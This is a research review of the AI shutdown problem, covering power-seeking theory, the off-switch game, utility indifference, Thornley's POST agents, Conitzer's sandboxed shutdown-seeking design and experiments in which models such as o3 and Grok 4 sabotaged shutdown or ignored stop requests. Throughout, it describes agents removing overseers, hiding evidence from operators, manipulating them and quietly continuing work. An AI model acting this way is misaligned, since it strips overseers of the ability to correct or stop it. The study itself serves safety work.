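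Tarsney expects the thesis to predict most where an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about any outcome serves every goal. It may predict little in a world of many strong parties, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things of value. An agent might also dislike seeking power in itself, but Tarsney replies that someone who knows nothing about its preferences should think it equally likely to like power. That reply holds for someone with no knowledge of the agent's preferences, but developers know something about them because they choose the training. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of actual systems will be close to random.

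### From avoiding shutdown to removing a person

Turner and colleagues write that the agents they model would generally stop people from deactivating them if physically able to, and conjecture that very patient agents would gather resources to the detriment of everyone else. Thorstad replies that the theorems establish only that agents avoid shutdown, and that the rest needs a separate argument. Turner and colleagues largely concede this, writing that they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" agents that seek power tend to disempower others.

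The maze has no people in it, so the agent enters the shutdown room only if it chooses to. Suppose we add a person who will send the agent to shutdown with probability p after it enters the corridor, unless the agent removes them. Removing the person always works but lowers the agent's average reward by c. We again draw the rewards of the four final rooms uniformly between 0 and 1. Removal is worthwhile only if p times the gap in reward between the best final room and shutdown is greater than c. If d = c/p and d is no more than 1, the share of goals for which removal is worthwhile is 3/4 − d + d⁴/4.

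| Cost of removal to the agent (c) | Person intervenes with probability 0.3 | Person is certain to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 45% |

In every row, three-quarters of agents would rather avoid shutdown, but the share with a reason to act against the person falls from 75 per cent when removal carries no penalty to none when the penalty is highest. The assumptions behind these figures still favour removal, since the attempt never fails and the agent has no gentler way of staying on, such as persuading the person or finishing the job early. As on the grid, announcing the shutdown strengthens the incentive to remove the person. With a penalty of 0.2, it raises the share from 13 per cent to 55 per cent.

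One party's power also does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, and none has a reason to silence the others. Parties compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. This happens when a person intends to use a working off switch on an agent that would rather keep running. Tarsney leaves to future work the question of when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal.

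The calculation with the added person also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each room is worth to it, as the original theorems about optimal policies do. An agent unsure of these values could benefit from a person who knows them better and can stop it.

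## A robot with an off switch: when an agent gains by deferring to people

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models one robot, one person and one proposed action. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person. But the person cannot write down exactly what that is, so the robot does not know whether the action would help or do harm.

The robot moves first and has three choices. It can act at once, without giving the person a say. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

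Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the robot waits, and the person knows the action's true value and always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is worth +10. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does best by leaving the switch alone, even without a rule telling it to obey.

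Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the robot's best alternative, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who can use it.

The result requires the person's decision to depend on what the action is worth. If the robot were switched off at random, waiting would give it, on average, a value between that of acting and that of being off, so it would do at least as well by choosing the better option itself. The grid agent in the earlier calculations was in this position, because its operator halted the programme with probability 0.3 whatever the programme was worth. Those calculations therefore left out any link between the operator's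 decision and the programme's worth, which is the only thing that could have made the operator valuable to the agent.

### Confident robots and fallible people

Now suppose the robot puts the chance of +10 at 0.95, and the person makes the wrong decision one time in five. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. Waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4. The robot does better by bypassing the person, even though its only goal is still the person's good.

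| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if the person never errs | Waiting, if the person errs one time in five | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 3.2 | 43% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 2% |

The more confident the robot is, the less error it tolerates from the person, and a robot that is certain will defer only to someone who never makes mistakes. The calculation uses the robot's own confidence, which may be misplaced. A robot that is 95 per cent sure that a harmful action is good, perhaps because its training never covered the hazard, calculates the same 8.5. People need the switch most in this case, but the robot has little reason to leave it working.

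The kind of error an overseer makes also matters. For the confident robot, waiting is worth 7.6 if the overseer wrongly stops one good action in five but never allows a bad one, and 9.3 if the overseer allows one bad action in five but never stops a good one. A confident robot therefore has more reason to bypass a cautious overseer than a lax one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting, compared with the next best choice, is

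gain = σ² × S − |μ| × C.

Here S measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as the action's value rises, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The formula compares the value of the person's judgement, which grows with the robot's uncertainty, with what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

Sometimes a robot should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making every robot extremely unsure, because such a robot is of little use. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose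 from.

### Where the reason to defer runs out

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that five statistics determine the robot's choice. Neth (2025) questions the assumptions in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, arguing that an AI agent may not value learning at all, and that even if it does, it may still fail to learn people's actual preferences. The robot also has to estimate the person's error rate correctly. If the person errs one time in fifty but the robot in the second example thinks the rate is one in five, it will bypass someone it should have trusted.

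Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot able to learn from sources other than the person might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025) and found that even an AI helping a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. The grid example shows how. Suppose that on half the days, the agent's sensors show that switching a line is worth +10 whatever the operator's screen shows. On the other days, switching is worth +10 if the screen is clear and −20 if it shows an alarm, and alarms appear half the time. Only the operator sees the screen, and only the agent sees the sensors.

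If the agent always asks, an operator who sees an alarm rightly says no, because saying yes would be worth −5 on average. Always asking is worth 5 on average. If the agent switches the line without asking on the harmless days and asks on the others, the average rises to 7.5. So the best joint plan bypasses the operator half the time, even though the agent and the operator want the same thing and neither makes a mistake. If the agent could tell the operator what its sensors showed, asking every day would also be worth 7.5. But Garber and colleagues found that a limited communication channel can sometimes make the AI defer less.

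Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already raised a more basic objection to relying on uncertainty. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it to find out what produces that. The agent will investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people, because their protests are not evidence against the definition of satisfaction it started with. In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty has to include the mistake that the person wants to correct, and designers may not have allowed for a mistake they haven't noticed.

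### Making an agent indifferent to its stop button

Soares and colleagues wanted agents that accept correction even when the agents are sure of their goals. In their definition, a corrigible agent must let people alter it or turn it off, and preferably help them do so. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

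The paper concentrates on a smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent's goal should meet five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make others press it.
4. Any systems it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

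Soares and colleagues reject the simple remedy of penalising interference and deception. An agent with such a penalty still has reason to search for ways of influencing its programmers that the definition of deception does not cover. They consider a system badly designed if it runs this search, even if it finds nothing. The grid agent, with its penalty of 30 for violating authority, is such a system.

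Another approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose, as before, that the finished programme is worth 100 and the operator will halt it with probability 0.3. If shutting down on command earns the agent 50, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85, so the agent would gain 15 by making sure that nobody presses it. If shutting down earns 150, leaving the button alone is worth 115, and the agent would gain 35 by making sure that somebody does. At exactly 100, it would gain nothing either way, but only while the programme is worth 100. If a cheap gas contract raised the programme's worth to 120, the agent would again have a reason to prevent shutdown.

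Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. This gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes a reward that adjusts itself to make the AI indifferent to the detonation. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's score after someone presses the shutdown button includes a correction, which they recalculate for every action the agent might take beforehand. The correction adds the score the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not give up any of its score to change the chance of a press.

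This meets the requirement to shut down on command, but until someone presses the button, the agent chooses exactly as it would if it were sure that nobody ever would. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and could spend an extra minute making sure the machines stop when someone presses the button. If nobody presses it, that minute is wasted. If somebody does, the correction compensates the agent for whatever it would have achieved otherwise, so it gains nothing from machines that stop. It therefore will not accept even the smallest inconvenience to make its machines obey, which violates the fourth requirement.

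The agent can also gain by "managing the news". Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the agent's button if the coin lands tails. It values this plan at 10, because it counts only the cases where the button isn't pressed, and with the arm in place those are all heads. An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after bad news, so that people press the button for it.

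Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin example. They are less hopeful about the machinery problem, because the method works by compensating the agent. Armstrong's own version avoids that problem but can still lead the agent to take bad gambles. An indifferent agent has no reason to oppose the person at the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working, whereas the unsure robot in the off-switch game does. The shutdown command is also hard to define, since an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped immediately.

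### Thornley's three theorems

Soares and colleagues tested particular formulas, so a better formula might have succeeded. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asked instead which general features make an agent interfere with its shutdown button. Thornley's agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The first theorem assumes that these choices use no resources and affect only the chance of a press.

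The theorem links what the agent prefers to what it does. If it prefers the prospect of staying on, it will reliably try to prevent a press, and if it prefers the prospect of shutdown, it will reliably try to cause one. Thornley proves this for any agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what it would do next after each choice.
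- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
- It does not mind probability shifting between prospects it is indifferent between.
- Its preferences are transitive, so that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting that prospect instead of the other.

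This conclusion doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button. Thornley's second theorem shows that an agent can only rarely lack such a preference if it meets the conditions on availability and transitivity and its preferences are also complete. Preferences are complete if, for any two prospects, the agent either ranks one above the other or regards them as exactly equal. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, every prospect it ranks above X also ranks above Y, and every prospect it ranks below X also ranks below Y.

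An agent built to discover facts might find anywhere from zero to five in a run, whether the run is short or long. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them, so it prefers one run to the other in at least 30. An agent that distinguishes finely enough between outcomes to be useful will therefore often care whether someone presses the button.

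In practice an agent usually has to give something up to interfere, and it might not interfere if it had to give up too much. The third theorem concerns how much it will sacrifice. The theorem keeps the conditions on availability, transitivity and completeness, and adds that two runs are equally good if the agent achieves the same amount at every step and the button is pressed at the same time. The agent must also be patient, meaning it will sometimes give up a little now for more later. Thornley proves that such an agent will in some cases sacrifice earlier achievement to prevent or cause a later press, and that the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice. For example, suppose it would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and that a step without discoveries is worth no more to it than shutdown. It would then give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown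 that would stop it from discovering the 101.

The agent's indifference to interfering looks like the easiest condition to break, since developers could train it to dislike touching the button, but Thornley thinks this cannot provide real assurance. An agent trained not to block people's access to the button may have learned to avoid only the methods it met in training, and there are many others, such as misleading arguments, threats, decoy buttons and copies of itself that ignore the button. Even a general aversion may be too weak if the agent later finds an opportunity far larger than any it saw in training. In the earlier calculation, a penalty of 30 failed in this way when the programme became worth 1,000.

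### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley chose to drop completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences may prefer neither of two prospects without regarding them as equally good. If it regarded them as equally good, the smallest improvement to one would make the agent prefer it. If the agent instead has a gap in its preferences, it may still prefer neither after one improves.

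Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is a whole run up to shutdown. The fact-finder would prefer five facts to four in runs of the same length, but would have no preference between runs of different lengths. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a rule called Neutrality+. If two options leave the same set of possible run lengths, the agent works out how well each option does for each length, adds up the results without weighting them by how likely each length is, and picks the option with the higher total.

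Suppose the grid agent can either work normally or spend effort interfering with the operator's switch. Interfering lowers its results by 5, however long it runs, but reduces the chance of an early shutdown from 0.3 to 0.05.

| | Working normally | Interfering with the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth if shutdown comes early | 40 | 35 |
| Worth if the agent runs its full term | 100 | 95 |
| Expected value for an ordinary agent | 82 | 92 |
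| Total for a Neutrality+ agent | 140 | 130 |

The ordinary agent interferes, but the Neutrality+ agent works normally, because interfering would worsen its results for every length of run and it gives no weight to the better chance of a long run. It chooses like a person who is certain they can't change when they will die. The rule applies only if an early shutdown is possible under both options, but very few acts would make one strictly impossible.

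*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) tested DReST, a reward scheme for training agents of this kind, on simple agents. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) then applied it to neural networks and language models. The networks move around small grids collecting coins of different values, and each grid has a button that delays shutdown. In one grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or it can press the button and reach one worth 4.

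The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier runs. The reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where i is the number of the run, a is how often the agent has already chosen this run length, k is the number of lengths available and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, repeating the first run's length in the second run multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05. Since the agent cannot remember which length it chose before, it does best by choosing at random each time. Dividing by m means that a long run with more coins on offer earns no more than a short run played equally well.

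Cullen and colleagues scored agents on usefulness, the share of the available coins they collected given the length of the run, and on neutrality, how evenly they chose between lengths. They trained networks with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on grids they had not seen in training. The PPO networks scored 0.74 for usefulness and 0.75 for neutrality, and the A2C networks scored 0.75 and 0.77. Their usefulness was 11 per cent (PPO) and 18 per cent (A2C) higher than that of agents trained simply to collect coins, perhaps because choosing at random discouraged them from memorising the training grids. A language model answering multiple-choice questions about such grids scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

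A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* goes beyond choosing evenly between run lengths in a coin game, and comes closer to testing whether an agent would leave a switch alone when interfering would help it. Language models could pay a cost to influence when shutdown occurred, a test unlike their training. Training lowered the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The share of questions on which paying was the likeliest answer fell from more than half to about zero for both models. This is a large change for such a simple method, but an agent that fully satisfied Neutrality+ would never pay merely to change the odds of shutdown occurring at one time or another. If a model had ten independent opportunities to pay and took each with probability 0.30, it would pay at least once about 97 per cent of the time.

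Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that POST imposes a heavy "safety tax", meaning performance lost in return for safety. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, a neutral agent collects 3 on average, while one that always presses the button collects 4. If the larger coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 instead of 100 and still get a perfect score for usefulness. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "usefulness". They reply that an agent that prefers longer runs may resist shutdown, and that Neutrality+ agents can be useful in the ordinary sense.

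Thorstad's point applies most clearly to these grids, where pressing the button fixes the length of the run. On a real power grid, the agent can seldom determine when it will shut down, so under Neutrality+ it would do its ordinary work as well as it could. But it would see no benefit in paying for backup power for its own computers, even if the utility wanted it to survive a storm. Developers would have to provide that protection themselves, which seems a modest burden if the rest of the design works.

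*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with the off-switch game. It treats the shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game, in which an AI helps a person whose preferences it does not fully know. It requires that complying always be a better choice for the AI than blocking a shutdown the person wants or causing one they do not want.

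### Making shutdown the goal

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) instead propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its developers put barriers in the way of shutdown and remove them once the AI has completed tasks for people. Such an AI has no reason to protect itself, but as Soares and colleagues had warned, an agent that badly wants someone to press its shutdown button might do harm in order to persuade them.

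Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the idea as a failsafe. The AI's primary goal is to shut itself down, and its secondary goal is to be helpful if it fails to do so. It therefore does its work if it is too weak to reach the switch, and turns itself off if it is strong enough to be dangerous.

Conitzer places the AI inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, and the shutdown button lies just outside it. The outer one is as strong as the designers can make it. Every dangerous ability should also give the AI a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For example, the designers could set up a public website that shuts the AI down if it visits once, and tell the AI about the site. If the AI ever gained unrestricted access to the web, it could immediately achieve its primary goal of being shut down and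 would have no need to use that access for anything else.

The goal needs careful wording, because an AI that wanted only to be off might destroy a great deal to ensure its shutdown, or build other AIs to check that it had succeeded. Conitzer therefore asks for a quick shutdown with little effect on the world, and accepts that this is hard to specify. Training could also interfere, because a language model that has learned to complete every task it receives might postpone its shutdown until it had finished its secondary task.

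Conitzer shows that nobody would ever create a dangerous AI under this scheme if four things hold for every dangerous combination of abilities:

- Some weaker combination is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between these two levels before they try a stronger one.
- That AI immediately escapes and presses the button.
- The developers then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

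In the proof, the AI in the second condition shuts itself down, and the developers stop before they reach the dangerous level. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and offers them to show how much would have to go right.

The last assumption is about what the developers do after the AI switches itself off, and no choice of goal for the AI can guarantee that it holds. Developers who have paid for a powerful model will be tempted to treat the shutdown as a fault. Conitzer worries that they would strengthen the inner sandbox and restart, perhaps several times and in competition with one another, until an AI had a dangerous ability they had not anticipated. Conitzer finds a similar weakness in designs that leave the decision to people, which work only if people can judge when an AI should stop and will stop it even while they are benefiting from it.

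The opposite problem arises if the AI fails to escape for years and people come to depend on it. A grid agent with this goal might find a way out on a January night. Conitzer suggests using puzzles that an AI would solve either at once or never, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

### Is it hard to stop an agent when it matters most?

In October 2026 the law professor Oren Perez, in *The Law of Stop*, judged that engineers had made real progress on resistance to shutdown but "stopped short of a robust solution". Thorstad questions how much depends on finding such a solution. To support their argument, people who fear that AI could cause human extinction need more than evidence that agents sometimes resist shutdown. They need what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Shutdown Difficulty, the claim that it is hard to design a competent agent that stops on request when its actions would lead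 to an existential catastrophe, and that does not try to prevent the request.

Thorstad argues that nobody has established this. He builds on his earlier point that agents usually have more than one goal, adding that a catastrophe would set back many of them. He also rejects Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits it. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if no albino snake appeared in its training.

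Thorstad objects that Thornley's first theorem leaves out people's request that the agent stop. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and wants to eat it, but once he asks, it would rather drop it, and does. According to Thorstad, adding a request changes the problem in two ways. The agent learns that people expect something terrible if it continues, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will no longer be indifferent between obeying and interfering.

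This objection doesn't refute the theorem, which leaves open which prospect the agent prefers. If a request makes the agent prefer shutdown, the theorem implies that it will try to bring shutdown about. Thorstad instead disputes the expectation that agents will prefer to stay on even after a serious warning. Whether they will depends on what they value.

Suppose continuing is worth +10 if all goes well and −500 in a catastrophe, and the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent. Continuing is then worth 4.9, so it continues. People now ask it to stop, and it knows they are ten times as likely to ask when a catastrophe is coming. Its estimate of the risk rises to about 9 per cent, continuing is worth about −37, and it stops. An agent that gives no weight to the harm raises its estimate by the same amount, but still values continuing at about 9 and carries on. To be willing to stop,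 an agent must count the catastrophe as a loss of at least 99, about a fifth of the actual 500. If people are a hundred times as likely to ask when a catastrophe is coming, about a fiftieth is enough.

This gives Thorstad considerable support. An agent does not need perfect values to respond to an emphatic and credible warning, and Thornley's argument that full alignment is difficult does not show that agents will lack even the limited concern this requires. But the calculation also depends on how the agent interprets the request. If it thinks the people in charge would ask it to stop whether or not there was any danger, the request gives it almost no evidence of danger.

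Deference also depends on someone making the request. Thorstad's dog drops what it has when asked, but it has good reason to eat the next thing out of sight behind a hedge. Thornley's agent can likewise keep people from pressing the off switch by hiding whatever would have led them to press it, and it then never receives the warning that was supposed to change its mind. An agent that merely obeys requests might hide this evidence, while one that wants to know what people think would not. Thorstad's definition of the problem covers attempts to prevent requests, but his reply to Thornley considers only what happens after a person has had the chance to make one.

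The two philosophers also set different standards. Thornley wants developers to have good reason to be confident that a particular agent will not interfere, while Thorstad wants evidence that catastrophic resistance is likely enough to justify large sacrifices in performance. Neither Thornley's theorems nor Thorstad's arguments meet the other philosopher's standard. Thornley's is more useful to an electric utility deciding whether to hand over its control room to an agent, since an agent that ignored the operator could black out a region without threatening humanity. Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks the experiments are too few and their tasks too harmless to show what would happen in a catastrophe.

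## Language models told to stop in the middle of a task

Shutdown resistance means continuing to work, or acting to avoid being stopped, after an authorised request to stop. The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish released the results in 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published them in 2026 as *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current AI agents.

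### A shutdown warning during a maths test

In Palisade's test, a model operates a computer by typing commands and must solve a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model receives a notice that asking for the next problem will shut down the computer. It can ask anyway and leave the work unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown mechanism and carry on. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that Palisade ran the test on models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and that some OpenAI models avoided shutdown by default. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the mechanism, sometimes even after being told to comply.

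Critics blamed the resistance on unclear instructions, so Palisade wrote stricter ones. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, one version warned the model that a shutdown message might come and told it "YOU MUST allow yourself to be shut down", even with the task incomplete, adding that "This should take priority over literally any other instruction." Most models then resisted less, but o3 and xAI's Grok 4 still sabotaged the shutdown, and Grok 4's sabotage rate rose from 93 to 97 per cent. TRT World (2025) also named these two as the exceptions. Palisade has found resistance in physical environments as well, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, an interview with Ladish.

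Palisade Research favours reinforcement learning as the explanation, since a model rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to put finishing ahead of following instructions. In its donation appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, Palisade writes that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks and are therefore harder to interrupt. It also concedes that most research of this kind yields existence proofs, which show that a model can behave in a certain way but reveal little about when or why it does.

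### The dispute over ambiguous instructions

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, published by Google DeepMind in July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda looked for the cause. They rebuilt the test from Palisade's transcripts and told the model to keep requesting problems until it received the message "Done", and then to submit all its answers. The third problem comes with a notice that the next request will shut the machine down, so a model that complies cannot submit its answers.

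They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several sets of conditions.

| What the model was up against | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance word about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance notice that a shutdown message may come and that it must comply | 84% |
| A clear statement that shutdown takes precedence over the task | 100% |
| The same statement, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it and that it will be wiped | 100% |
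| The original instructions, but with shutdown only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7 per cent in the first row is the share of runs in which Gemini immediately requested the next problem. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted everything else as non-compliance, even an attempt to save the answers first, so the other 93 per cent of runs were not necessarily all sabotage. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so its 93 per cent for Grok 4 is much more serious.

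Their clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. When Gemini failed to comply despite advance notice, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or at least keep its progress. In 89 per cent of those failures, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. One of the researchers later compared Gemini to an escape-room player who hears that taking the key will end the game early. The player might reasonably assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key without ending the game.

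Palisade replied that ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation, because some models resisted even very explicit instructions. Resistance also rose when Palisade moved the instruction to comply from the user's part of the prompt to the developer's part, which models are normally supposed to give more weight. Harder maths problems made almost no difference, although they should have made the test look less like a trick. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own version of the test and confirmed that those prompts worked less well than their own. They took this as further evidence that small changes in wording have large effects, which makes the test too noisy to measure a mild preference for survival.

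The last row of the table is the most informative for instrumental convergence. All three models complied every time once they had submitted their answers. A model that valued staying on for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist then as before, while one that resisted only to finish the maths would have had no reason left. The result counts against a survival drive, but it is what one would expect of Omohundro's chess robot.

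A critic made a similar point in the discussion beneath *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. On this view, the models' reasoning favours avoiding shutdown because that would help with their task, but explicit instructions outweigh this, so clearer instructions suppress the behaviour without removing the reasoning behind it. A defender of the study replied by distinguishing narrow instrumental convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt its assigned task, from general instrumental convergence, in which training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself in any situation. The defender thought the experiments showed at most the narrow kind, which is much less worrying because people who can set a model's goal in a prompt can also set its limits there.

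The critic thought the distinction made little difference to the danger. If nearly every task gives a reason to avoid shutdown, a model can rediscover that reason in each new session without any lasting goal, and people would have to anticipate and forbid each harmful shortcut. The evidence so far partly supports both sides. One sentence about precedence stopped three models from resisting, even under threat of deletion. But Palisade's sentence meant nearly the same thing and failed with Grok 4, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that theirs would work in other settings. Shutdown would also have interrupted only a maths quiz, so the results don't show what the models would do with more at stake.

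### Stop requests during ordinary programming work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) studies the question across a wide range of programming jobs instead of in a single staged conflict. The method takes a recording of an agent at work, cuts it off partway, inserts a stop request and records what the model does next. Before the test, the model learns that a trusted operator exists and that it can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which reveals whether the operator sent it.

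The recordings come from three sources: SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair bugs in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, where they do jobs through a command line; and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. Biyani and colleagues took 50 tasks or sessions from each and tried six kinds of stop request at ten points in each recording. The requests ranged from a plain "Stop now, please" to notices of an emergency, a cancelled task or a nearly exhausted budget. With seven models, this made 63,000 tests.

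The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 8.5 per cent and Kimi K3 at 3.9 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 1.1 per cent on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench and complied every time on SWE-chat.

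Grok 4.6 is a successor to the model that sabotaged 97 per cent of Palisade's runs, but the two tests are too different for us to credit xAI with the improvement. Palisade gave its models a shutdown mechanism they could tamper with. Biyani and colleagues recorded only the next response and blocked any commands the model proposed on the benchmarks. Their test also starts when the request to stop arrives, so it would give a perfect score to an agent that had manipulated its operator into never making the request, as Thornley's agent might.

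Some details fit an instrumental explanation. On all three sources, models were least likely to resist when they were told that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes, which left them little to gain by finishing. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent near the end, and for DeepSeek from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent, as models claimed more often that the work was nearly done. Other details fit less well. On SWE-chat, models resisted an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer almost as rarely as a cancellation, although the halt left the task as valuable as before. On Terminal-Bench, resistance peaked in the middle of the recordings and then fell.

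In most of the failures on the benchmarks, the model issued its next work command without refusing or asking for a delay. An operator who watched only for explicit refusals would have missed most of them. On SWE-chat, by contrast, about 70 per cent of failures were explicit postponements or refusals, and 61 per cent came after the signature check had confirmed that the request was genuine.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could have made all these rates better than they would be in ordinary use. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Their average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to their average of 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The SWE-chat figures are therefore probably the best guide to everyday behaviour, though the models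 under test may have judged the likelihood of a test differently.

### When the model cannot tell who sent the request

Biyani and colleagues also ran the benchmark tests without a trusted operator or a way to check signatures, so the request arrived as plain text. They then planted a stop request in files and query results that the model read during its work. A model should ignore such text, because anyone able to edit a file could have put it there. Planting instructions this way is called prompt injection, and attackers use it to take control of agents.

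| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

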